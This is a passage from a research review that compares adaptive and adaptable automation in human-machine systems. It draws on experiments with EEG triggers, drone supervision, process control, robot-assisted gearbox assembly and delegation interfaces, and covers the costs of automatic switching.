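A study of timing would have to be much larger than earlier ones. If each person worked under every condition on separate days, and their scores on different days had a correlation of 0.5, about 200 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a timing effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If each person worked under only one condition, the study would need about 400 people per condition.

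A sixth condition would be worth adding, with switches timed by a simple count of current tasks, as in the naval and queueing models. If this worked as well as the EEG, designers could time switches well without putting electrodes on anyone.

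## Which works better, adaptive or adaptable automation?

If help works better at some moments than at others, either a trigger or the operator has to choose the moment. Johnson's meta-analysis combined adaptive and adaptable automation, so to find out which works better, researchers need experiments that test both on the same task. They have run only a few, and four of these provide most of the evidence here.

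### The case for each side

One argument for adaptive automation is that managing automation takes attention. Operators who control it themselves have to monitor their own performance, judge whether help is worth having, ask for it and then adjust to doing less. Rouse argued that they have the least attention to spare when they most need help. An adaptive system also doesn't depend on operators noticing that they are struggling or being willing to give up a task.

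One argument for adaptable automation is that the operator knows things the system may not. She may know that the next ten minutes will be quiet, or that she is ignoring an alert on purpose. A factory worker knows his shoulder is sore, but a camera pointed at him probably won't detect it. The operator also knows what the automation is doing, because she set it. An adaptable system is also easier to design, since it needs no sensors, thresholds or model of the operator.

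*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1979 work psychology model by Robert Karasek, in which strain develops when a job combines high demands with little control. On this view, control over a machine can be good for people even if it gives them slightly more to do, especially in routine jobs that otherwise offer little control.

The two sides are partly talking about different drawbacks. Operator control takes attention every time the operator considers asking for help, even if she decides against it. System control causes problems when a switch is wrong or surprises her. Which drawback is larger depends on how good the trigger is and how much trouble it is to ask, so an experiment with one trigger and one button can't show which kind of control works better for every system.

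Gloria Calhoun, who worked with Ruff on the US Air Force's drone experiments, favored adaptable automation in a 2022 article called *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. According to Berretta and colleagues, she argued that people should have priority in deciding the level of automation, partly because she was concerned about transparency, trust and accountability as machines become more autonomous. Automatic changes that operators can't predict, or that seem unreasonable to them, may make them less aware of the situation and less willing to accept the system.

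She also found that publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those on adaptable automation by about ten to one. She wanted researchers to spend less effort on building the ideal adaptive system and more on testing adaptable automation with an efficient interface.

The ten-to-one ratio shows where researchers have put their effort, which is no evidence that either approach is better. But it does mean that designers have had far less practice at making operator control easy, and a clumsy control could make the whole approach look bad. (Some researchers have tried to combine the two, as de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, in *Best of Both Worlds*, did in an interface for controlling drones.)

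### A brain signal against a button

Bailey and colleagues expected their EEG system to beat the spacebar. They ran two experiments, each with usable results from 36 students. The students practised for 20 minutes and then did three 15-minute trials. In the first experiment, half used the EEG system and the other half were their yoked partners. In the second, half used the spacebar, which gave them 10 seconds of automatic tracking, and the other half were yoked to them.

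These were the averages for the four groups. Lower is better for workload and for both kinds of error:

| What set the switches | Workload (0–100) | Tracking error | Fuel error | Faults caught | Gauges recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own EEG | 58.6 | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% |
| A partner's EEG | 63.3 | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% |
| Own button | 73.5 | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% |
| A partner's button | 60.5 | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% |

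The people with the button rated their workload about 15 points higher than the people with the EEG system did, a difference of about one standard deviation (p = 0.006). The technical report found no other significant difference between the groups, but they may still have performed differently, because a comparison with 18 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference.

According to the abstract of the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), people with the EEG system were also more aware of the gauge settings. In the technical report, they recalled 68 percent of the gauges and people with the button recalled 64 percent. That gap is about a seventh of a standard deviation, far too small to be significant in a simple comparison of 36 people. The journal article may have scored or analysed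 the answers differently. Because the two accounts conflict, the difference in awareness is much less certain than the difference in workload.

The EEG and the button are also hard to compare because they were tested in separate experiments. Bailey and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one or the other, and only the first experiment involved electrodes. The amount of help probably differed too. Most people with the button had the automation on about 7 percent of the time, pressing it roughly six times in a 15-minute trial, although a few had it on for up to 40 percent.

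The second experiment avoids these problems by comparing the people with the button to yoked partners, who got the same few seconds of help at the same moments. The people with the button had a workload 13 points higher (p = 0.016) and 43 percent more fuel error (p = 0.002). Neither the amount of help nor its timing can explain these results. The main difference between the groups was that the people with the button had to decide when to ask for help.

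The workload scores support the same conclusion. The three groups that made no decisions about the automation all averaged between 58 and 64, and only the group with the button scored higher. People whose own EEG drove the switches did not report significantly less workload than people who got a partner's schedule. So the EEG system's advantage over the button probably had little to do with measuring brain activity, and a simple timer might have worked as well.

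Using EEG to control the switches may have helped people who are prone to complacency about automation. Before the first experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about everyday automated devices to measure how likely they were to become complacent. Among those who got a partner's schedule, the half more prone to complacency recalled fewer gauges than the other half. Among those whose own EEG controlled the switches, the two halves did about equally well.

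The result may not extend to adaptable systems whose controls work differently. Each button press gave participants ten seconds of automatic tracking, so a full minute took six presses, each made after the task had returned to them. Bailey and colleagues accept that a longer period of automation, or one the operator could end, might have worked better.

They also found that people who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload, and they suggest that managing the automation distracted these people from tracking. Tracking badly could equally have led people to press the button more, because the instructions told them to press it when they felt their performance slipping. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's three trials as if they came from three people, which would make the link look more certain than it is.

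The table also shows that the group with the lowest tracking and fuel errors was the one yoked to the button, most of whom tracked by hand about 93 percent of the time. This suggests that automatic tracking wasn't much use in this task. If so, the task was a poor test of who is better at choosing when to turn it on.

### Two experiments with performance triggers

In 2012, Brian Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Raja Parasuraman compared adaptive and adaptable automation in the Air Force's multi-drone simulation. Each participant did some trials in which a performance trigger set the image task's level of automation, and others in which they could change it themselves at any time through an on-screen window. Testing the same people in both conditions avoided one weakness of the EEG comparison.

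Ruff and Calhoun report that when people controlled the level of automation themselves, they did slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun think that choosing the level kept people alert to unexpected events, while managing it slowed them down.

The levels people chose could also explain both results. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the computer went ahead unless they vetoed its answer. Less extraverted participants tended to choose the medium level, at which it waited for their consent. If people gave themselves more automation than the trigger would have, they had more attention left for noticing changes, whether or not choosing kept them alert. Ruff and Calhoun don't report the average level in each condition, so their explanation remains a guess.

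The slower image times may be misleading for a similar reason. In Miller's version of the simulation, the computer's answer went through automatically if the person did nothing, but only after a delay longer than people's average response time. If Kidwell's version had a similar timer, someone who let the computer's answer go through would have recorded a slow time without doing any extra work.

According to Berretta and colleagues, Kidwell and colleagues also associated operator control with more confidence and more workload. Kidwell's group concluded that an adaptive scheme "might be more effective" overall. Calhoun was one of the group's four authors, so her 2022 article was a change of emphasis.

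Jürgen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell published a longer test in the same year. They trained 36 people for three hours to run a simulated, highly automated process-control system, then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group had event triggers, one had performance triggers and one controlled the automation themselves.

None of the three arrangements had a clear advantage in performance. The people with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and were more self-confident. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, tiredness and anxiety than either other group.

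Something about the performance trigger, rather than system switching in general, probably caused the extra strain. The system also did the switching when events were the trigger, and this caused no more strain than operator control did. People may have felt judged by the performance trigger, since each increase in automation meant that they had been doing badly. Or they may have found it easier to see an event coming than to predict their own score.

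The noise partly tested the argument that people under pressure can't manage their own automation. If stress alone made operators bad at this, the adaptive groups should have had an advantage, but they had no clear one. However, noise doesn't give a person more tasks or alarms to handle, so the results are weaker evidence about operators with too much to do. The experiment was also small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 12 people, too few to reliably detect a difference between two groups smaller than about 1.2 standard deviations.

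The workload results are harder to reconcile. Both experiments used performance triggers, but operator control was more demanding than the triggered automation in Kidwell's experiment and less demanding in Sauer's. Two differences might explain this, though neither explanation has been tested. Sauer's participants had much more training, which may have made the automation easier to manage, and their test lasted four hours, long enough for an irritating trigger to wear them down.

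### A robot that sets its own speed

The newest of the four experiments took place at a real workstation. Berretta and colleagues had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm that held the gears, put parts in place and inserted screws. Each person first built one gearbox by hand and then four with the robot. The robot's speed changed while the division of work stayed the same. A change in speed is not a switch by the definition used so far, so the experiment is indirect evidence about changing levels of automation.

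In the static condition, the robot always moved at 65 percent of its top speed of 500 millimetres a second. In the adaptable condition, it started at 65 percent, and the person could press buttons for 30, 65 or 100 percent. In the adaptive condition, a camera measured how close the person's head and hands were to the robot's gripper and updated the speed five times a second. The robot stopped at 0.25 metres or less and ran at top speed beyond 0.75 metres. In between, the rule was

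speed = 500 × (distance − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

When the person was half a metre away, for example, the robot moved at 250 millimetres a second. It moved faster than the static robot whenever the person was more than about 58 centimetres away.

The averages over the four gearboxes were:

| | Static (10 people) | Adaptable (11 people) | Adaptive (6 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time per gearbox (seconds) | 446 | 381 | 320 |
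| Flow (absorption in the work) | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Task demands | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The adaptive robot was significantly faster than the adaptable one (p = 0.023), and both were faster than the static one. Berretta and colleagues call the speed comparison somewhat "unfair", because the static robot could not speed up. A static robot set to a higher speed would have finished sooner.

That objection doesn't apply to the comparison between adaptive and adaptable, since both robots had the same top speed. The adaptable robot should even have been able to finish faster, because someone who pressed the fastest button at the start and left it there would have had a robot that never slowed down when they came close. Most people in the adaptable group did raise the speed to 100 percent quickly, but their times varied about twice as much as those in the adaptive group. Some probably left the robot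 slower for longer, or had more stoppages, which also counted towards the time. If slower settings explain the gap, the adaptive system was faster because it used higher speeds that people in the adaptable group could have chosen but didn't. They may have had good reasons, such as feeling safer.

Apart from production time, the experiment found no clear difference between adaptive and adaptable control in how people worked or felt. People with the adaptable robot felt they had more autonomy and reported higher demands, but both differences were significant only in comparison with the static robot. The same was true of the greater flow with the adaptive robot, and of how well people felt the workplace suited them.

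Even the production time result is based on six people in the adaptive group. Berretta and colleagues recruited 31 people and excluded four for failing a check on whether they had noticed how the robot's speed was controlled. If the groups started out roughly equal, most of the four must have come from the adaptive group. Several people may therefore not have realized that the robot was adapting to them, and the flow ratings in that group would come only from those who did.

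The demands of operator control seemed to shrink with practice. Between the first gearbox and the fourth, ratings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 in the adaptable group and from 2.0 to 1.4 in the static group. But they also fell from 2.7 to 1.3 in the adaptive group, so the gap between the adaptable and adaptive groups hardly changed. With so few people, these results only justify running longer experiments.

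### Does this answer Calhoun?

Berretta and colleagues' article, whose title reverses Calhoun's, is a qualified reply to her. They argue that in structured, undemanding work, people may value a smooth workflow more than direct control, because having to ask whether the speed is right interrupts their concentration. They think control might matter more in riskier or more demanding work.

This is almost the opposite of Rouse's view that people are least able to manage the automation when their work is demanding. Both could be right if they apply to different decisions. An air traffic controller may want to decide before a busy period which tasks the computer will take, but be unable to spare the attention for that decision once the aircraft arrive. None of the four experiments tested this by letting people set the automation in advance in one condition and only during the busy period in another.

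The older results don't refute Calhoun either. She was arguing for adaptable automation with an efficient interface, and a button that has to be pressed again every 10 seconds is not one. In the trials that Vogl and colleagues ran with 24 Army aviators, a prompt suggested when to hand over a task and the aviator decided whether to do it. Average NASA-TLX ratings were between 60 and 62 whether the aviators decided or the system switched by itself. This suggests that the effort lies more in watching for the right moment than in pressing the switch. (The prompts make this a system with shared authority, so it is not a test of purely adaptable automation.)

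The gearbox experiment is a harder case for her. Its control was about as simple as possible, and people changed the speed only about once on average, yet they still found the work more demanding than people with the static robot did. Perhaps having a choice keeps a person wondering whether to use it. But the ratings were low in every group, and Berretta and colleagues point out that slightly higher demands may be welcome in a dull job.

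None of these experiments can address her concern about accountability. A manager or regulator might want a person to decide when the machine takes over, even if a trigger chose slightly better moments, because someone has to answer for the result. Measurements of speed and workload can show how much that choice slows the work or adds to the person's workload, but not whether the accountability is worth it.

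### Which differences recur?

The most consistent result is that people feel more confident or more autonomous with adaptable automation. Experiments by Kidwell, Sauer, Berretta and their colleagues found this in three quite different tasks, although Berretta's found it only in comparison with a static robot. Sauer's participants were more confident and more active with adaptable automation, but they did not perform clearly better.

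The next most consistent finding is that operator control adds workload. This appeared in the EEG and drone experiments, and more weakly in the gearbox one. The best evidence comes from comparing the people with the button to their yoked partners, because the two groups differed only in the need to decide. The added workload seems to depend on how much effort the control takes, and a stressful trigger can outweigh it, as in Sauer's experiment.

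Neither adaptive nor adaptable automation consistently performs better. The adaptive robot was faster, the drone operators noticed slightly more when they set the level themselves, and the other two comparisons found no clear difference. Both differences could come from how much automation people had, or how fast it ran, rather than from who controlled it. The evidence on awareness is also divided, since the drone result favours operator control and the disputed gauge result favours control by the EEG.

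A designer choosing between the two therefore has little reason to expect better performance from either. If the trigger is unreliable or makes people feel judged, operator control looks safer, and it is usually cheaper to build. If people would have to ask for help often and at busy moments, the case for a trigger is stronger. The main results of the four experiments are:

| Experiment | Task | Sample | Trigger and operator's control | Performance | Workload | Attitudes |
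|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Simulated cockpit | 36 students across two experiments (18 adaptive, 18 adaptable), plus 36 yoked partners | EEG; button for 10 seconds of automation | No significant difference | Higher with the button | Not compared |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Supervising several drones | Same people in both conditions; number not given by Ruff and Calhoun | Performance; selection on screen | Adaptable slightly better at noticing changes, slightly slower on images | Higher with adaptable | More confidence with adaptable |
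| Sauer and colleagues | Process control, in quiet and noise | 36 people in three groups | Events or performance; operator's own choice | No clear difference | Highest with the performance trigger | More self-confidence with adaptable; more anxiety with the performance trigger |
| Berretta and colleagues | Gearbox assembly with a robot | 27 people (6 adaptive, 11 adaptable, 10 static) | Distance from the robot; three speed buttons | Adaptive fastest | Higher with adaptable than static | More autonomy with adaptable, and more flow with adaptive, each compared with static |

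## How well do people manage automation they control themselves?

The students with a button in Bailey and colleagues' experiment found it demanding, but the extra workload might be worthwhile if people ask for help at the right moments. To do that, they have to notice when they need help, judge whether the machine would do better, and have time to change the setting.

### Noticing the need for help

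People seem to notice fairly well when a task is difficult. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) let 17 US Army aviators automate any of the four tasks in the Army's task battery whenever they liked. The aviators were more likely to follow the battery's prompts to turn on automation when their workload was high.

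Without a prompt, participants' choices depended on the task. In 68 trials of about five minutes each, they automated the fuel pumps in 59 and tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the gauges in 24. This makes sense because the pumps and tracking need constant adjustment, while the radio and gauges need attention only now and then.

Handing over tasks also seemed to help. The task score was about 1.06 points higher for every extra 10 percent of the time that an aviator had the automation on, although the automation's own work presumably counted towards that score. The aviators did not feel that their workload was lower, perhaps because they kept checking what the automation was doing.

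### Choosing how much the machine explains

Asking for an explanation takes the same kind of judgement as asking for help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. A computer recommended one and was right 80 percent of the time. The low transparency setting showed how heavily the computer weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The high setting added graphs of how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students could use these to spot a condition the computer had missed.

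Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, and so to use the advice more accurately. In the first experiment, 73 students chose the explanation setting for 50 missions and had it chosen for them in 100 others. When they had a choice, they asked for the fuller explanation on 39 percent of missions. They rated those missions as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They asked for it about equally often whether a mistake would cost them a little of their bonus or a lot.

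Having the choice did not make them more accurate. They accepted good advice 91 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when they always got the fuller explanation and 88 percent when they never did. They were no better at catching bad advice. In a second experiment, 88 other students asked for the fuller explanation on 43 percent of missions and were no better at telling good advice from bad than they were with either fixed setting.

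Students in these experiments may have had little to gain from requesting the fuller explanation at the right time, because it did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad even when they had no choice about seeing it. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments, the fuller explanation did improve accuracy, which suggests that students who requested it on fewer than half of the missions asked for it too rarely. The team hesitates to draw this conclusion because students requested it mostly on hard missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

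### Judging the machine

An operator who knows that a task is hard still has to decide whether the machine would do it better. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) reports that people accepted a computer's classifications more often when they thought it was more reliable than they were. This is a sensible rule, but it requires people to estimate both the computer's reliability and their own accurately. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time but believes it is 85 percent will turn down a machine that is right 80 percent of the time. In the study, people's estimates of the computer's reliability were inaccurate at first, and a period of poor performance lowered their opinion of it long afterwards.

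Opinions may also have little effect on what people do. In Ranes and colleagues' study, aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, and their answers to two trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. But five minutes is a short time to notice such a difference. The study also had only 17 people, so it was likely to detect a link between trust and use only if the link was strong (a correlation of about 0.6).

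A longer process-control experiment also found that a system's reliability during training had little effect on how well people later performed or how complacent they became. Forty people trained for three hours on a system that was right either always or half the time, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was right either always or 60 percent of the time. An unreliable system during the test lowered people's performance and self-confidence, while those with a reliable one became complacent.

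Complacency is a problem even for operators who judge the machine correctly on average. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets using a computer's recommendations. Their accuracy fell sharply when the computer was wrong, and it fell further with a computer that was right 80 percent of the time than with one that was right 60 percent of the time. People with the more reliable computer had more reason to rely on it and less practice at catching its mistakes.

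### Who chooses more help?

People also differ in how much attention they can spare for managing a machine. Attentional control is the ability to focus, ignore distractions and shift between tasks. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, measured it in 303 students with a questionnaire, then tested 18 low scorers and 18 high scorers. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in earphones, and the students had to pick out the ones that lasted a shorter time. A computer that was right 90 percent of the time could help. Students could work alone, answer first and then see the computer's answer, let the computer answer and veto it if they disagreed, or use a mix of the last two.

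Students with low attentional control let the computer answer first for 44 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with high attentional control. The second group worked without any help for 30 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the first. The pattern suggests that people who need more help choose more of it, but it was not statistically significant. (Calhoun and colleagues' link between extraversion and the level chosen is another sign that personality matters.)

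Thropp and colleagues then gave 32 other students a fixed level and concluded that people do better with an assigned level than with a chosen one. The evidence is weak. They compared different people in separate experiments, and half of the second group had to use the most automated level available. Also, only the first group's averages included answers that students gave before seeing the computer's.

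It is more revealing to compare the students with the computer. Thropp and colleagues used a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(share of targets caught) − z(share of non-targets mistaken for targets)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone guessing scores 0. The computer caught 90 percent of the targets and mistook 10 percent of the non-targets for targets, so its score was about 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

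Students who had to let the computer answer first, but could veto its answer, averaged 2.27. They would have done better on average if they had never used the veto. Students who had to answer first averaged 1.77, even after seeing the computer's answer.

The best choice depended on the task. Across both assigned levels, students with the computer's help scored 2.84 on the tones, better than the computer alone, but only 1.37 on the lines. So they should have stayed involved with the tones and left the lines to the computer. The students in the first experiment, who could choose, let the computer answer first more often for lines than for tones, but the difference should have been larger.

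### Choosing once and leaving it

People who can change the level of automation as often as they like tend to change it rarely. In the process-control experiment with 40 people, most participants seldom switched between the six available levels. They settled on one that relieved them of most of the work but left the decisions to them. In Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments, 16 of the 73 students in the first and 33 of the 88 in the second kept the same setting for all 50 missions.

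Some operators do almost everything themselves, as did most of Bailey and colleagues' students who had the button. Others hand over the routine work and never take it back. Both groups avoid the effort of deciding repeatedly. For these operators, adaptable automation is mainly a way to choose a fixed level that suits them. This is useful because people differ so much, but it doesn't adjust the amount of help to the workload.

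Being able to switch between levels of automation can make people feel better about their job, even if they never switch. *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) reports an online study in which 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers did the same simulated air traffic control tasks. Some participants had automation that helped them analyse information, some had automation that also helped with decisions, and the rest could switch between the two.

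The people who could switch rarely did, yet they were highly satisfied, tended to feel more autonomous and took a more positive view of their own role. Their performance was no worse and their workload no higher than with fixed automation, which is unsurprising, since a person who never switches is working with fixed automation. Still, merely having the choice did them little harm, whereas the gearbox workers who could set their robot's speed found the work more demanding than those who could not.

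### Stepping in after a fault

An operator who picks a setting and leaves it must still step in when the automation fails, and may have very little time to do so. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested this with 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. The employees ran a simulated chemical plant and had to keep seven measurements, such as tank levels and temperatures, within set ranges.

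The participants trained until they could run the plant by hand for 10 minutes without causing a safety shutdown. On each of four later days, they ran it for 20 minutes under each of four arrangements:

- **Manual:** the operator controlled every pump and valve.
- **Intermediate:** the computer proposed a correction when a measurement was drifting, and carried it out if the operator approved.
- **Adaptable:** the operator could hand over any of four sections of the plant, as long as the sections that fed it were also automatic.
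- **Automatic:** the computer ran everything unless the operator stepped in.

In every run, customers changed their orders twice and equipment failed twice. These were the average times that at least one measurement was out of range:

| Arrangement | In the minute after production resumed with a new order (seconds) | In the minute after a fault (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
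| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that adaptable automation ran the plant almost as well as full automation but did not leave people ready to deal with faults. They had hoped it would do both. In an earlier experiment with 101 students, they found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate arrangements. But those students had only an hour with the simulation, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it.

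The results are less discouraging than this conclusion. Compared with the intermediate arrangement, adaptable automation saved 4.5 seconds after each new order but lost 4.9 seconds after each fault. The experiment had as many faults as order changes, but in a plant where faults are much rarer, adaptable automation would keep the measurements in range more of the time.

Time out of range may matter more after a fault, though, because it can lead to a shutdown. The rate of shutdowns after faults was 0.11 with the adaptable arrangement and 0.06 with the intermediate one. But a single participant caused 23 shutdowns, about half the total, so this difference may be due more to that person than to the automation. Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests for these averages.

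It is also unclear why people were slower to deal with faults when more of the plant was automatic. They may have been less aware of what was happening, but the awareness test was too easy to show this. When the simulation paused for questions about recent events, average scores were between 5.73 and 5.81 out of 6 in all four arrangements. The controls may explain part of the delay. When a pump lost pressure, the operator had to adjust its flow, which meant first switching the pump to manual if it was automatic.

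### Calling a play

Dividing up work by switching pumps one at a time is slow. A human supervisor more often names a job, mentions the details that matter and leaves the rest to the team. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, by Christopher Miller and Parasuraman (2007), proposed that people should be able to instruct machines in the same way, through a "delegation interface". (A different Miller tested the weighted performance trigger.) Their design, Playbook, is named after the book of rehearsed moves that a sports team can start with a short call.

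Playbook relies on the operator and the computer sharing a description of the work, which divides each job into parts and each part into smaller ones. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", whose parts include getting a drone into the air, flying it close to the target and photographing the target. The flight to the target is divided into shorter flights between points on the map.

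The operator can give instructions at any of these levels. If she is busy, she can call "Overfly target", and the planning software chooses the aircraft and the route. If she has more time or a particular concern, she can order the take-off and the flight separately, or set every point on the route herself. She can also call the whole play but restrict how the software carries it out, such as by setting an altitude.

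Miller also wanted the operator to decide how freely the machine may act. His seven degrees of authority mostly follow Sheridan's levels, ranging from the operator keeping the task to handing it over completely. He added monitoring, in which the operator makes the plan and the machine points out problems.

The software can have different degrees of authority over different parts of one play. It might need approval to launch a drone, for example, but be free to choose the route. Another setting limits the resources it can use, such as the number of aircraft. In this scheme, a level of automation combines the size of the machine's task, its authority and the resources it may use.

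Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested a simple version of a flexible delegation interface in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises a team of robots. They reported in 2005 that it improved performance. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, considered this only a partial validation in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), because the game was fairly simple. They warned that delegation might still increase workload and that operators might take a long time to switch tasks. The game also takes only a few kinds of move, so a short list of plays can cover most of it. A real mission is more likely to need a plan that nobody has written in advance.

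### Paying for competence

Miller and Parasuraman based delegation on a trade-off. They argued that when automation makes a system more competent, meaning able to act correctly in a wider range of situations, the operator has more work or is less able to predict what the system will do.

Suppose a drone mission involves 20 choices. An operator who makes all of them will be busy, but nothing about the plan will surprise her. If the software makes all 20 and she doesn't check them, she has little to do but may not know which drone is flying or where. Checking every choice would restore much of her workload. With a delegation interface, she can make the five choices that matter most to her and accept some uncertainty about the other 15.

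Adaptive automation spares the operator the work of switching but leaves her less certain of what will happen. Freedy and colleagues thought this uncertainty could outweigh the benefits if the system changed without the user's approval or knowledge.

The Idaho results roughly fit the trade-off. Participants reported the most workload with manual control, followed by the intermediate, adaptable and automatic arrangements, and their responses to faults became slower in the same order. But slow responses are only indirect evidence that people found the plant hard to predict. A proper test would have to measure competence, workload and predictability in the same experiment.

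The trade-off can also change. An unexpected choice does no harm if the operator wouldn't have minded it, and an operator who has watched a play many times can predict most of it without checking. Training and familiar plans can therefore reduce the uncertainty without adding much work during the mission.

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) applied the same reasoning to explanations. Automation would save people no mental effort if they had to follow everything it did and why. He proposed that the operator's instructions should determine what the system reports to her. For example, if she has set an altitude, the system should warn her when it can't hold that altitude, but it needn't report every turn on a route she left open.

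### Making the controls easier to use

Researchers have rarely given people the same automation with different controls, so the evidence on particular control features is mostly indirect. One promising feature is a default setting that people can change but don't have to. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students had to choose how much explanation they wanted before every mission, and they reported more workload than when they had no choice. In the second, students started with the short explanation and could click a button at any time to see more, and having this choice did not significantly increase their workload. But the two experiments measured workload differently, so the default may not explain the different results.

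The options should also match how people think about the work. In Thropp and colleagues' mixed option, the computer answered first for lines on the right of the screen and tones in the right ear, and the student answered first for those on the left. Students hardly used it, possibly because it required a separate strategy for each side. Handing over a whole tank or a whole flight is probably easier, because the operator can tell at a glance which jobs are still hers.

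Taking a task back should be at least as easy as handing it over. The operators in Idaho had to switch a failed pump to manual control before they could correct it. If adjusting the pump had also switched it to manual, they would have had one fewer step to take when time was shortest.

Operators can also make some of their choices before the work gets busy. Freedy and colleagues designed templates for common missions, such as reconnaissance, in which the operator fills in some details beforehand and leaves the rest to the software. During the mission, the same panel shows the state of every robot, and the operator can open a more detailed view if one has a problem. An optional assistant suggests the next step and draws attention to urgent problems. Their article describes the design and plans for testing it but reports no results.

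## What does unpredictable switching cost?

An operator who changes the division of work herself, by calling a play or pressing a button, knows that it has changed. When the system changes it, she has to find out. In Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off, automatic switching spares her the work of making the change but adds this uncertainty. She may not know whether she or the machine is doing a task, or she may need time to resume it. The task may go back and forth between them. She may also start to work in ways that trigger or avoid a switch.

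### Not knowing who is doing what

Charles Billings and David Woods objected to adaptive automation as early as 1994. As Prinzel quotes them, they argued that automation built around the technology had left people less involved in the work and therefore less aware of the situation. They called adaptive automation, as it then stood, "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to be responsible for a flight's safety.

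Their objection is more about authority than confusion, but the two are connected, because a pilot can't answer for a task she doesn't know is hers. Prinzel also cites Earl Wiener, who observed in 1989 that in airliners with ordinary automation, one pilot often couldn't see what the other was doing, and crews were less clear about who did what than in older cockpits. With an adaptive system, the automation as well as the pilots can change who does what.

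Pilots also lose track of automation that only they can switch, so the objection needs evidence that varying the level of automation makes things worse. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in the US Air Force's drone simulation that provides some. When new imaging targets appeared, operators had two tasks. They first assigned the targets to drones and then rerouted the drones to reach them. Each task had a low level of automation, which left more of the selections to the operator, and a high level, which did many of the steps automatically. On average, people finished both tasks faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low.

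The participants had reported fairly low workload, so the team repeated the experiment with harder, more frequent tasks. Performance was again better when automation levels were similar, this time across several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun see this as evidence of mode errors, in which people act as if the automation were in a different setting.

That is an inference from the scores. People may also have been slower with mixed levels because they had to change how they worked from one task to the next, even if they knew exactly what the computer was doing. The experiments compared combinations of levels and did not test switching during the work. Ruff and Calhoun give no times, so the size of the effect is unclear.

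The result still matters for adaptive automation, because a trigger that raises the automation level of one task but not of a linked task leaves the two at different levels. Ruff and Calhoun warn that such a change, meant to relieve an overloaded operator, could do more harm than good if it confuses her. Changing both tasks together might avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide which levels match. For example, a choice of alternative routes may not be equivalent to a choice of alternative assignments.

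Dividing a single task can cause similar trouble. Morrison describes a US Navy experiment by Gluckman and colleagues in which the computer took over all or part of a gauge-monitoring task. When it took over only part, the operator had to spot each abnormal reading and then work out whether responding was her job or the computer's. According to Morrison's summary, dividing the task raised workload and left people with relatively poor awareness of how the automation was performing. This is more direct evidence than the drone experiments provide, because the operator had to decide who should respond to every signal.

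People can also miss a switch. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation’s Unintended Consequences*, reports three studies at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, each with 40 people, mostly military officers. All participants used a version of NASA's task battery. In the second study, everyone tracked a target by hand for 10 minutes and had automatic tracking for another 10. Six participants misread which setting they were in. Rowan then expanded the instructions, which helped later participants.

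In the third study, the setting changed during a continuous 20-minute run. The training now covered these changes, and the task battery gave six cues about the current setting. Even so, 15 participants did not immediately notice when automatic tracking was on. Rowan thinks the cues weren't conspicuous enough to draw attention away from the tracking.

Failing to notice that automation has ended would be worse than failing to notice that it has started, because nobody would be steering. A person who misses the start may keep steering unnecessarily, which mostly wastes effort. More conspicuous cues might help with both problems. Getting the person's consent might also help, since Vogl and colleagues found that aviators kept a better understanding of the situation through voluntary handovers than through forced ones.

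### Picking a task up again

An operator who notices the switch may still perform worse at first when she resumes a task the machine has been doing. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, call this initial drop in performance an automation deficit. She may respond more slowly or less accurately, or feel stressed or not in control. Some earlier studies had found a deficit in manual control tasks and others had not.

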